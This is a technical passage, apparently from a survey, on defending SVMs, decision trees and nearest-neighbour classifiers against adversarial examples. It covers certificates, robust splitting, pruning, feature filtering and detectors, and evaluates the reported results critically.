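Kernel space here means the implicit space in which a kernel SVM is linear. Each input $x$ has an image $\psi(x)$ there, and $k(x,x')$ is the dot product of two images. The squared distance between two images is

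$$\|\psi(x)-\psi(x')\|^2=k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x').$$

For an RBF kernel, an input that moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in $L_2$ norm therefore has an image that moves by at most

$$\varepsilon'=\sqrt{2-2\exp(-\gamma\varepsilon^2)}.$$

The reverse is not true, because most points in the ball of radius $\varepsilon'$ are not the image of any input. The images of all inputs lie on a curved surface, while an attacker in kernel space could leave that surface and move straight against the weight vector. The ball thus gives a valid but pessimistic bound. An input with label $y$ withstands every perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ if

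$$y\,g(x)>\varepsilon'\,\|w\|,\qquad \|w\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j y_i y_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

Anyone can compute this certificate from a trained RBF SVM. The table applies it to the earlier one-feature example, with a positive support vector at 0, a negative one at 2, and an input at 0.5.

| $\gamma$ | Score | Certified distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
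| 100 | $1.4\times10^{-11}$ | below $10^{-12}$ | 0.5 |

The bound is almost exact for the wide kernel but useless for the narrow one. An appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues states the relation between the two balls as an equality, but only the inequality holds. With $\gamma=1$, for instance, moving the input by 0.35 lowers its score to 0.22, while the kernel-space ball allows a score of zero.

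The bound is even looser for attacks in the $L_\infty$ norm. To cover a change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, $\varepsilon$ has to be 1.74, and the attacker cannot use most perturbations of that length.

### Adversarial training with the kernel-space bound

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, train against the larger ball. In kernel space the SVM is linear, so the worst-case loss has the same form as before:

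$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot\psi(x_i)+b)+\varepsilon'\|w\|\bigr).$$

This penalty gives every example its own budget, unlike the one in the theorem of Xu and colleagues. The objective is convex, but computing the kernel for all pairs of training examples would be slow. Each step of the algorithm therefore uses randomly chosen examples and approximates the kernel with random cosine waves.

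Wu and colleagues tested the method on pairs of image classes. The table shows their accuracies for telling cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for FGSM and PGD. ZOO is the finite-difference attack mentioned earlier.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | ZOO | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF SVM, ordinary | 75.7% | 65.1% | 63.3% | 47.3% | 52.8% | 18 min |
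| RBF SVM, adversarial | 75.2% | 74.7% | 66.4% | 51.8% | 54.9% | 19 min |
| Linear SVM, adversarial | 73.7% | 70.0% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 671 min |

Adversarial training lowered the RBF SVM's clean accuracy by half a point and added almost no time. It raised accuracy by 9.6 points under FGSM but only 3.1 under PGD. For the digits 0 and 4, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 89.4% to 95.5%.

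These gains are less certain than they look. For a linear SVM, a single FGSM step already finds the worst $L_\infty$ perturbation, so PGD with the same budget can't reduce accuracy further. Yet the linear SVM's accuracy is almost ten points lower under PGD than under FGSM. On the digits, its accuracy under PGD is 98.8%, higher than its clean accuracy of 98.4%. Either the attacks had different budgets, or they did not work as intended.

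The Carlini-Wagner results raise a similar doubt. That attack has no fixed budget, so a working version should fool an SVM on nearly every input. An accuracy of 95.5% means the attack failed on most digits. Wu and colleagues also do not report the distortion. The certificate above would be a better test of their SVMs because it doesn't depend on an attack.

### Penalising the gradient

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* describes a method that stays in input space. Close to a training example, a smooth score is roughly linear, with the gradient $\nabla f(x_i)$ in the role of the weights. The dual-norm argument then applies to the gradient. For an $L_\infty$ attacker and two classes, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* gives the objective

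$$\min_f\ \sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\bigr)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1\Bigr]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2.$$

The first term is the logistic loss. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so to first order an attacker can raise the loss by at most the second term. The third term is the usual penalty on the size of $f$ in kernel space.

Besides the usual weighted sum of kernels, the solution needs the kernels' derivatives:

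$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)+\beta_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}k(x,x_i).$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ mainly set the height of the score around each training example, and the vectors $\beta_i$ adjust its slope. For a 28 × 28 image, $\alpha_i$ is a single number and $\beta_i$ has 784. With ten classes and 60,000 images, the general form would have 471 million coefficients. Giving each image one direction that all the classes share reduces this to 48 million but makes the problem non-convex. The method also requires a twice-differentiable kernel, which rules out the Laplacian kernel.

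Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating a perturbation for each example. At each step, the algorithm moves the perturbation along the current gradient and clips it to $\pm\varepsilon$. It then moves the vector $\beta_i$ against the perturbation, which flattens the score around that example.

On all three main image datasets, the resulting classifier took larger perturbations to fool than any other model in the per-image comparison, including adversarially trained networks. But its clean accuracy was only 88.4% on KMNIST, compared with 90.5% to 93.1% for the other kernel classifiers, and was the lowest of all the models on FashionMNIST.

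Training was also slow. With ten classes it took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression. With two classes it took 15 minutes instead of 5 seconds.

The larger problem is that the boundary can be close even when the score is flat at the training points. Suppose an SVM uses an RBF kernel with $\gamma=100$ and has a positive support vector at 0 and a negative one at 0.4, with equal weights. The score at 0 is about 1 and its slope is about $-0.000009$, so a linear approximation puts the boundary more than 100,000 units away, when it is actually at 0.2. The gradient penalty is nearly zero for such a classifier and would not improve it.

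The penalty can therefore help only if the kernel is wide enough for neighbouring examples to influence each other's slopes. The penalty could also make gradient attacks fail without moving the boundary, because it flattens the score at the kind of point where they start. The researchers attacked the trained classifiers with PGD and SPSA, so the tests with the logarithmic score and other starting points are needed here too.

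### Kernel width and smoothness as a defence

Changing the kernel's parameters takes much less computation than adversarial training. The researchers varied three of them in kernel ridge regression, keeping the other settings fixed, and attacked each version with PGD.

With the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally raised accuracy under strong attacks but sometimes lowered it on clean data. The Gaussian kernel showed no consistent trend, and its best length scale depended on the dataset.

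The experiments varied smoothness using the Matérn family of kernels, which ranges from the rough Laplacian kernel to the smooth Gaussian kernel. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. On FashionMNIST the differences were small and followed no clear pattern.

The ridge penalty $\lambda$ made little difference unless it was large. Large values improved accuracy under strong attacks on the three grey-scale datasets but lowered clean accuracy, and they did not consistently help on SVHN. The weights in ridge regression solve $(K+\lambda I)\alpha=Y$, where $K$ holds the kernel values between training examples and $Y$ the labels. When $\lambda$ is very large, $\alpha$ is close to $Y/\lambda$, and the classifier picks the class with the greatest total similarity to the input. This total averages over many examples, which may explain the added robustness and the lost accuracy.

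A narrower kernel moves the boundary as well as flattening the score between training points. As the kernel narrows, $K$ approaches the identity matrix, all training examples get nearly equal weight, and the closest one dominates the score. Ridge regression then gives almost the same labels as a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier. Depending on the data, the resulting boundary can be farther from the test inputs than that of a wider kernel.

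An evaluator can separate the two effects in the nearest-neighbour limit, where the exact $L_2$ distance to the decision boundary is computable. They can train a very narrow kernel, confirm that its labels agree with those of the nearest-neighbour classifier, and compare the distances that PGD finds with the exact ones. If PGD's distances are much larger, the narrow kernel is mostly hiding the gradient. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on the image datasets, but Han and Rubinstein's results suggest that hidden gradients account for much of the apparent robustness. Their ratio attack fooled a narrow-kernel SVM that had mostly withstood plain gradient descent.

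Xu and colleagues give an extreme example of a narrow kernel, one that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Away from the training points, an SVM with this kernel gives every input the same label, the sign of $b$. An attacker can rarely change that label, but it is wrong half the time when the two classes are equally common. Because a low attack success rate can accompany poor accuracy, a sweep over kernel widths should always report clean accuracy as well.

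### Retraining on attack samples

A defender can also attack the trained SVM, add the altered inputs to the training set, and retrain. In *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) tried this on linear, polynomial and RBF SVMs. Much of their data was synthetic, with two Gaussian clusters around opposite corners of a hypercube, but they also used datasets of network intrusions and Twitter accounts. Over 20 rounds, they added PGD samples to the training set with the label "malicious".

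Retraining made the polynomial and RBF SVMs more robust but less accurate on unaltered data, while the linear SVM kept its accuracy but gained little robustness. In one comparison, the average error on unaltered data rose from 0.02% to roughly 50%. Attacks built on the original SVMs still worked on the retrained ones, and finding a strong new attack took milliseconds.

Meyers and colleagues describe the growth in computing time as exponential in their abstract but linear in their results. Retraining was slow either way, because each round adds examples and having less clearly separated classes adds support vectors.

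The failure is partly due to the budget of one standard deviation per feature. With two equally common classes, a feature's standard deviation is at least half the distance between its class means. This budget therefore always reaches the limit derived above, at which even exact worst-case training of a linear SVM does no better than setting all weights to zero. Retraining could not have produced a linear SVM that was both accurate and robust at that budget.

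The labels are another likely cause. If the attack starts from a harmless input, the altered version is still harmless, but retraining labels it malicious. The SVM then learns to flag inputs close to ordinary harmless ones. Worst-case training instead keeps each example's original label.

Even with a sensible budget and correct labels, retraining is weaker than minimising a worst-case bound, because the stored samples do not change when the SVM does. For a linear SVM, a set of stored perturbations $\delta_k$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ protects an example against a drop in score of

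$$\max_k\,(-y\,w\cdot\delta_k)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q.$$

The right-hand side is the drop that a new attack can achieve. The two sides are equal only if one of the stored perturbations is the worst one for the new weights. Suppose the defender stores the worst $L_2$ perturbation for $w=(3,4)$ and retraining changes the weights to $(4,-3)$. The stored perturbation now has no effect on the score, but a new attack in the new worst direction lowers it by $5\varepsilon$. The dual-norm penalty accounts for this change because it depends on the current weights at every step of training.

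Generating new attack samples at every training step, as in adversarial training of neural networks, comes closer to the worst case, but how well this works depends on the attack. In experiments by Meyers and colleagues, the error an attack caused correlated more strongly with its step size (0.54) than with its running time (0.18). A defender who retrains an SVM should therefore retune the attack's step size before testing the new model, because running the old attack for longer may miss new weaknesses.

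## Training more robust trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers

A defender can also train decision trees against the worst case. Trees have no weight vector to penalise, so the defence changes how training picks each threshold. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the defender changes the stored training points or the distance measure. The budgets below again apply to the vector the classifier receives.

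### Choosing a threshold for the worst case

Tree training tries many thresholds on each feature and keeps the one that separates the classes best. A common measure of this separation is the Gini impurity, which is $1-p_0^2-p_1^2$ for a group of points in which the two classes have shares $p_0$ and $p_1$. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of points on each. When the classes are equally common, a perfect split scores 0 and a useless one scores 0.5.

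This score ignores how close the points are to the threshold. Suppose a feature has values 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.52 and 0.54 for five harmless files and 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.85 and 0.90 for five malicious ones, and an attacker can change any value by up to 0.1. A threshold of 0.56 separates the classes perfectly, but five of the ten files lie within 0.1 of it. In the worst case all five cross, and each side then has equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. A threshold of 0.36 misclassifies two harmless files, but no file is close enough to cross it.

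| Threshold | Errors, no attack | Gini score, no attack | Errors, worst case | Gini score, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.36 | 2 | 0.29 | 2 | 0.29 |

Ordinary training picks a split threshold of 0.56. Robust splitting compares the worst-case scores and picks 0.36, which adds two errors on unaltered files but avoids three under attack.

### Finding the worst case quickly

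An attacker can put each point within the budget of a threshold on either side of it. Five such points allow 32 arrangements, and a thousand allow far too many to check. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use the fact that a split gets worse as the shares of the two classes sent to the left become more equal. In the example, the worst case sends three fifths of each class to the left. For boosted trees, they try only four arrangements: no points move, all points within reach go left, all go right, or all switch sides. Switching sides is the worst case in the example, but on other data the worst case may not be among the four, and the threshold can then look safer than it is.

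*Treant* (2019) describes a more flexible method. It sorts the points into those that always go left, those that always go right and those the attacker can send either way, and assigns the last group the larger of the two possible losses. The defender can model the attacker with rules, but training is slow.

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduced GROOT, a faster algorithm for choosing robust splits. The worst-case Gini score depends only on how many points of each class are on each side of a split and how many can cross it, so GROOT can compute the score almost immediately with a formula. GROOT also tries the thresholds at which an attacker becomes able or unable to move a point across, such as 3.1 and 3.5 for a point at 3.3 and an attack budget of 0.2. After choosing a split, it passes each point to the side where the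 attacker would put it, so deeper splits also train on attacked data.

GROOT accepts a separate limit on how far each feature can move in each direction, which suits features that can only increase. It can also assume that only malicious points move, since the sender of a harmless email has no reason to get it blocked. In the example, this assumption improves the worst-case score of the 0.56 threshold to 0.38, but the 0.36 threshold is still better.

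All these methods choose one split at a time without looking ahead. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses GROOT and Treant as its baselines because they had the best results among such greedy methods.

### How much robust splitting helps

Chen and colleagues measured exact $L_\infty$ distances for some of their models. For boosted trees that separate handwritten 2s from 6s, robust splitting raised the average distance from 0.064 to 0.315 and lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 99.7%. On cod-rna, a dataset of RNA sequences, the distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%.

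A weaker attack would have understated the benefit of robust splitting on the digits. An attack that uses only predicted labels estimated the distance for the ordinary trees at 0.168, more than twice the true value. Measured with that attack, robust splitting made the trees 2.4 times as robust, but the exact figure was 4.9.

The MNIST digits are also an unusually easy case. More than 80% of the pixels are exactly black or white, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot push most of them across a threshold near the middle of the range. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, found that their robust trees placed almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while ordinary trees often placed them close to 0 or 1. Features whose values fill the whole range lack this advantage, because some values will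 lie close to any threshold.

### Boosting with a certificate

Andriushchenko and Hein train boosted trees to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For stumps, they can compute the worst case exactly. Each stump tests one feature, and an $L_\infty$ budget applies to each feature separately, so the attacker's best choice for one feature doesn't affect the others.

The three stumps from the earlier example have thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 on $x_1$ and 0.3 on $x_2$, and each votes +1 or −1. Their votes on the input $(0.4, 0.2)$ total −3. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can raise the votes on $x_1$ from −2 to 0 and the vote on $x_2$ from −1 to 1. The total becomes 1, so the attack succeeds. With a budget of 0.05, no vote changes, so the input is certifiably robust.

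The features share an $L_2$ budget, however. With a budget of 0.12, the attacker can cross either of the two nearest thresholds but not both, so adding up the attacker's best results for each feature would overestimate the attack's effect.

Deeper trees test several features each, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the crude bound described earlier, which adds up the values of the attacker's best leaf in each tree. Each new tree lowers the loss at this bound, and training also makes the bound tighter. For ordinary trees on the 2s and 6s, the error under attack is 100% according to the bound and 89.6% according to an exact solver. For trees trained with the bound, it is 4.1% according to the bound and 3.8% according to the solver.

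The table shows the clean error followed by the exact error under $L_\infty$ attack.

| Data and budget | Ordinary boosting | Trained on attack samples | Robust splitting (Chen) | Certified boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.0% / 27.0% | 0.7% / 13.1% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% / 55.2% | 26.6% / 46.8% | 22.1% / 40.3% | 27.3% / 35.7% |
| cod-rna, 0.025 | 3.4% / 37.6% | 10.9% / 24.8% | 10.2% / 24.2% | 6.9% / 21.3% |
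| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 0.4% / 89.6% | 2.3% / 15.1% | 0.5% / 6.9% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| Two traffic signs, 8/255 | 0.9% / 6.0% | 1.0% / 8.4% | 1.5% / 9.7% | 2.6% / 4.7% |

Certified boosting had the lowest error under attack on all eight two-class datasets tested, though it usually raised the error on clean data. On the traffic sign data, the other two defences did worse under attack than no defence.

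On all ten MNIST digits, certified boosting had an error of 12.5% under attack at a budget of 0.3, compared with 8.1% for the best certified neural network at the time. By 2022 a network had reached 6.9%, according to figures that Voráček and Hein collected. Trees that test one pixel at a time are a poor choice for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the boosted trees misclassified 58% of unaltered images and up to 75% under attack at a budget of 8/255.

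### Training time

Gerlach and colleagues compared the training methods in 2025 and tuned each for both clean and robust accuracy. The table shows their median results on Ionosphere, a small set of radar measurements, and on a larger set of card payments. The $L_\infty$ budget was 0.04 for Ionosphere and 0.00015 for the card payments.

| Method | Ionosphere: clean | Robust | Training | Payments: clean | Robust | Training |
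|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 92% | 83% | 0.15 s | 77% | 10% | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary boosting | 85% | 80% | 0.19 s | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 94% | 92% | 0.53 s | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Chen's robust forest | 94% | 88% | 0.28 s | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
| Chen's robust boosting | 91% | 80% | 0.29 s | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Certified boosting | 92% | 90% | 36 s | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |
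| Treant forest | 91% | 88% | 2,905 s | – | – | over the time limit |

GROOT forests were about as robust as certified boosting but trained in a small fraction of the time. On Ionosphere, GROOT was more than 5,000 times faster than Treant, although Vos and Verwer had described it as a hundred times faster.

The results on the payment data need some caution. Gerlach and colleagues chose the budget so that about 10% of a forest's correct predictions would fail, yet the ordinary forest in the table lost 87% of them. They also point out that a classifier can look robust by giving nearly every input the majority label, and suspect that ordinary boosting sometimes did this. Certified boosting has identical clean and robust accuracy here, which would fit the same explanation. Reporting accuracy separately for each class would show whether either classifier did this.

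On three of the six datasets, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness was about as robust as the specially trained models, so a defender should try tuning one first. Verification time also matters, because tuning requires verifying many candidate models. GROOT forests and Chen's robust forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while certified boosting took about a tenth as long to verify as to train.

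### Adding attack samples to the training set

Retraining on attack samples is simpler but less reliable. Kantchelian and colleagues added adversarial examples in each round of boosting, which made their trees more robust in $L_0$ but less robust in $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. These examples changed as few features as possible, so the trees never trained against small changes to many features. Chen and colleagues add that boosting never revises its early trees, so those trees remain as vulnerable as before.

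Samples that match the attacker's norm work better. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, training on $L_\infty$ samples cut the error under attack on the 2s and 6s from 89.6% to 15.1%. That was still four times the error of certified boosting, and many thresholds remained close to 0 or 1.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, published in July 2026, reports a version of adversarial training that retrains a finished model once. The researchers ran Square Attack on training examples, added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set, and trained again. They measured robustness as the average accuracy under attack over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

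On phishing data, XGBoost's score under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On network-intrusion data, the random forest's score rose from 0.184 to 0.340 and XGBoost's by 0.075. But the forest was still only 7% accurate at the largest budget. Its score under HopSkipJump did not change, so part of its gain may apply only to the attack that supplied the samples.

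Retraining lowered the random forest's score on the phishing data from 0.769 to 0.720. The researchers think samples at the full budget were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and suggest tuning the budget. The drop may also be partly noise, since two measurements of the forest before retraining gave 0.793 and 0.769.

The finite-difference attack ZOO made XGBoost look more robust than it was. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.981 without an attack and 0.980 under ZOO, but only 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.362 under Square Attack. As with the stumps, ZOO's small steps gave it no slope to follow, and taking ten times as many steps made no difference. On each of four datasets, XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over five random seeds, was 0.53 to 0.58 higher under ZOO than under Square Attack.

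A defender who tested only with ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost needed no defence. The same defender would then have thought that retraining made it worse, because its ZOO score fell from 0.977 to 0.928 while its score under Square Attack doubled. (Those two ZOO scores are XGBoost's. The random forest's hardly changed.)

### Removing training points

A nearest-neighbour classifier is easy to fool where training points of different classes lie close together. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes adversarial pruning, which removes as few points as possible so that the remaining points of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ is the budget. The points to remove are the smallest set that includes at least one point from every pair that is too close. With two classes, standard matching algorithms find this set efficiently.

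For the ten files above and $r=0.1$, the harmless files at 0.52 and 0.54 are too close to the malicious ones at 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. Removing the two harmless files fixes this with the fewest removals. The boundary of a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier then moves from 0.56 to 0.39, inside the gap where robust splitting put its threshold.

After pruning, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classifies every remaining training point under any change smaller than $r$, because the altered point is less than $r$ from its original position and more than $r$ from every point of another class. This argument doesn't cover new inputs, which may lie between the classes, or classifiers that use more than one neighbour.

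In the paper's experiments, pruning made several kinds of classifier, including trees, more robust than training on attack samples did, but the measured distances varied widely with the attack. Some attacks search only regions that contain training points of another class. An evaluator should also give such an attack the points that pruning removed. Otherwise, pruning may weaken the attack without making the classifier more robust.

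*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that, as the training set grows, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on pruned data approach the classifier with the best robust accuracy at radius $r$. Classifiers trained with an earlier pruning method instead approach the one with the best clean accuracy, which may not be robust.

### Learning distances and prototypes

Many nearest-neighbour systems learn a distance that weights and combines the features. Training this distance only for clean accuracy can make the classifier much less robust. Wang and colleagues tested the popular method LMNN on MNIST and found a clean error of 3.2%, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary Euclidean distance. Under the exact attack with an $L_2$ budget of 1, LMNN's error was 99.9%, compared with 27.4% for the Euclidean distance. They then trained the distance to increase the certified radius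 instead, which lowered the clean error to 2.4% and the error under attack to 22.2%.

Voráček and Hein replace the training set with 400 learned prototypes per digit. Training moves the prototypes to increase the average certified distance, with a cap so that a few very safe inputs can't make up for many weak ones. The table shows exact robust accuracy on MNIST, except for the neural network, where it shows certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

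| Classifier | Clean | $L_2$ budget 1.5 | 1.58 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained for robustness | 97.3% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| Earlier prototype method | 95.8% | 69.7% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 52.1% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| Certified network (GloRob) | 97.0% | – | 62.8% to 81.9% | – |

The prototypes have a better guarantee than the network, but the network may be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be as high as 81.9%. A loose bound can greatly understate robustness. The original bound for the earlier prototype method certified only 34.4% at a budget of 1.58, while the exact calculation gives 67.1% for the same classifier.

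### What the certificates cover

A certificate holds against every attack within its budget, including attacks not yet invented, but it applies to only one input and one norm. An $L_\infty$ certificate of 0.3 on an MNIST image guarantees only 0.3 in $L_2$, although some perturbations within the $L_\infty$ budget have an $L_2$ length of 8.4. An $L_2$ certificate of 1.5 guarantees only $1.5/28\approx0.054$ in $L_\infty$.

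The boosted trees above have certificates for $L_\infty$ only. The prototypes use Euclidean distance, so Voráček and Hein could compute exact results for three norms. Robust accuracy was 96.2% at an $L_1$ budget of 1, 95.6% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.3, and 85.8% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. It was also 85.8% against an attacker who could choose any of the three.

If the classifier receives handcrafted features, the certificate covers changes to those features. With LBP, even a large certified distance between histograms may guarantee very little robustness to pixel changes.

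## Defending through the features, and checking that a defence holds

A defender can also keep the ordinary training method and change what reaches the classifier, by dropping features, filtering the input or rejecting inputs that look unusual. These defences take little computing power and are easy to add to an existing system. Many have looked strong only because the attacker in the test did not know about them.

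### Projecting onto fewer features

In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) trained linear SVMs on inputs reduced by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most, and the defender keeps only the top few.

A direction in which the data hardly vary can influence the score only through a large weight, and an $L_2$ attacker exploits large weights. Suppose an SVM relies equally on a feature with values of ±1 and another with values of ±0.1, so its weights are 1 and 10. The input $(1, 0.1)$ has a score of 2 and is $2/\sqrt{101}\approx0.2$ from the boundary. Removing the second feature halves the score to 1 but increases the distance to 1, so the attacker must change the input about five times as much to cross the boundary.

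On MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues kept 80 of 784 components. At an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 20%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.6%. The attacker knew about the projection and used the exact formula for linear SVMs. The formula still applies because a linear map $B$ followed by a linear score is linear:

$$w\cdot(Bx)+b=(B^{\top}w)\cdot x+b.$$

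The attacker therefore uses $B^\top w$ in place of $w$. An attacker who was unaware of the projection and targeted the original SVM succeeded only 2% of the time, so testing against that attacker alone would have understated the risk tenfold.

The gain was smaller on a set of 561 handcrafted features from phone motion sensors. Keeping 70 components cut the attack's success rate at the same budget from 77% to 48% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.7% to 94.4%. The budget is a distance between feature vectors, so it doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to change the sensor recordings.

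If $B$ is invertible, training on $Bx$ is equivalent to replacing the SVM's usual penalty $w\cdot w$ with $w^\top(B^\top B)^{-1}w$. The defence is therefore a form of regularisation that penalises weights on low-variance directions more heavily, and an evaluator should compare it with lowering $C$. It is suited to defending against $L_2$ attackers. Discarding features can backfire against an attacker who changes only a few features, because spreading the weights over many features helps against that attacker.

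How effective a defence looks also depends on the baseline. Carlini and Wagner tested PCA as a defence for small neural networks on MNIST in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Fooling the best version, which used 25 components, took almost three times as much distortion as fooling the same network on all the components. But almost any ordinary, undefended convolutional network was even more robust, and also more accurate.

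### Smoothing, thresholding and quantising

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) filter images before passing them to a neural network. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, they multiply it by $2^i-1$, round it, and divide by $2^i-1$. With one bit, this is a threshold at 0.5. They also use a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median value in a small window.

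The table shows the accuracy of a network on MNIST digits. The attacker knew the network but not the filter.

| Filter | Clean | Iterative $L_\infty$ attack | Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold | 99.3% | 87% | 83% | 0% |
| 3 × 3 median | 99.0% | 14% | 51% | 67% |

Thresholding erases small changes to many pixels but not an $L_0$ attack, which turns a few pixels almost fully black or white. The median filter removes isolated pixels but does little against the $L_\infty$ attack. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a 2 × 2 median filter raised average accuracy under eleven attacks from 2% to 77%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

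These gains shrink or vanish when the attacker knows about the filter. Carlini and Wagner tested a 3 × 3 mean filter, which undid 80% of the attacks built against the network alone. When they attacked the filter and the network together, the average distance from the original image was no larger than for the undefended network. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an adaptive attack whose images remain misclassified after either colour reduction or smoothing. Hafemann and colleagues found that removing background noise from signatures worked well, but they tested it only against attackers who did not know about it.

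With a linear SVM, an evaluator can often calculate the effect of a filter exactly. A mean filter is linear, so the formula with $B^\top w$ applies, though the pixel limits need extra care. A threshold isn't linear and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a linear SVM on thresholded pixels is a sum of one-pixel stumps, so its worst case under an $L_\infty$ budget is as easy to compute as for boosted stumps. In that worst case, each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold flips if that helps the attacker, and the other thresholded values stay the same.

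### Random subsets of features

A defender can train several classifiers on random subsets of the features and average their scores. For image forensics, Chen, Tondi and colleagues proposed selecting features at random and keeping the selection secret from the attacker.

Averaging linear SVMs gives another linear SVM, so the distance from an input to the decision boundary can again be computed exactly. Suppose one SVM has weights $(2,0)$, another has $(0,2)$, and both have zero offset. Each gives the input $(1,1)$ a score of 2, and each has its boundary at distance 1 from that input in every norm. The averaged SVM has weights $(1,1)$ and gives the same score. Its boundary is at an $L_1$ distance of 2 and an $L_2$ distance of 1.41, but the $L_\infty$ distance is still 1.

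Picking one of the two SVMs at random for each query is worse than averaging them if the attacker can try again. Lowering the first feature by slightly more than 1 succeeds half the time, so the probability of at least one success in three attempts is 7/8. An evaluation of a randomised defence should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

The closest strong test of random feature subsets used dropout, which randomly disables units inside a neural network. The defence runs the network repeatedly and flags inputs whose predictions vary. When the attacker did not know about the defence, it caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker did know, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, although the average $L_2$ distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose about fivefold but remained imperceptible. Carlini and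 Wagner considered this the only one of ten detection defences that they had not completely broken. Dropout acts on learned features, so whether random subsets of handcrafted features would do as well is an open question.

### Combining handcrafted and learned features

Handcrafted and learned features might fail in different ways, so a defender might combine them. The simplest design joins the two feature vectors and trains one SVM on them. The attacker can follow the gradient of the whole score or concentrate on whichever extractor is easier to manipulate. If small pixel changes cause large jumps in the LBP features, adding learned features does not remove that weakness.

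Another design uses two classifiers and accepts an input only if both do. An attacker who wants a forged signature accepted has to fool both, and so has to move the input at least as far as the larger of the distances needed to fool each one alone. Getting a genuine signature rejected requires fooling only one. In the signature experiments, classifiers using handcrafted features were easier to fool into rejecting genuine signatures, so requiring agreement would make those signatures no safer than using handcrafted features alone.

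Papernot and colleagues combined five kinds of classifier by vote, all using raw pixels, but tested the combination only against attacks aimed at one member at a time. An attacker who knew about the vote could design a more effective attack.

### Detecting and rejecting odd inputs

Xu, Evans and Qi don't recommend relying on a single filter. Their full system compares the network's predicted probabilities before and after filtering, and rejects the input if they differ too much. It detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and wrongly rejected about 5% of legitimate images. The attackers in this test did not know about the detector.

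Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded feature squeezing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by using stronger settings for existing attacks, with minimal visual distortion. The adaptive attack in *Adversarial Example Defenses* produced images that the network misclassified in the same way with and without filtering, which kept the difference between the two outputs below the detection threshold.

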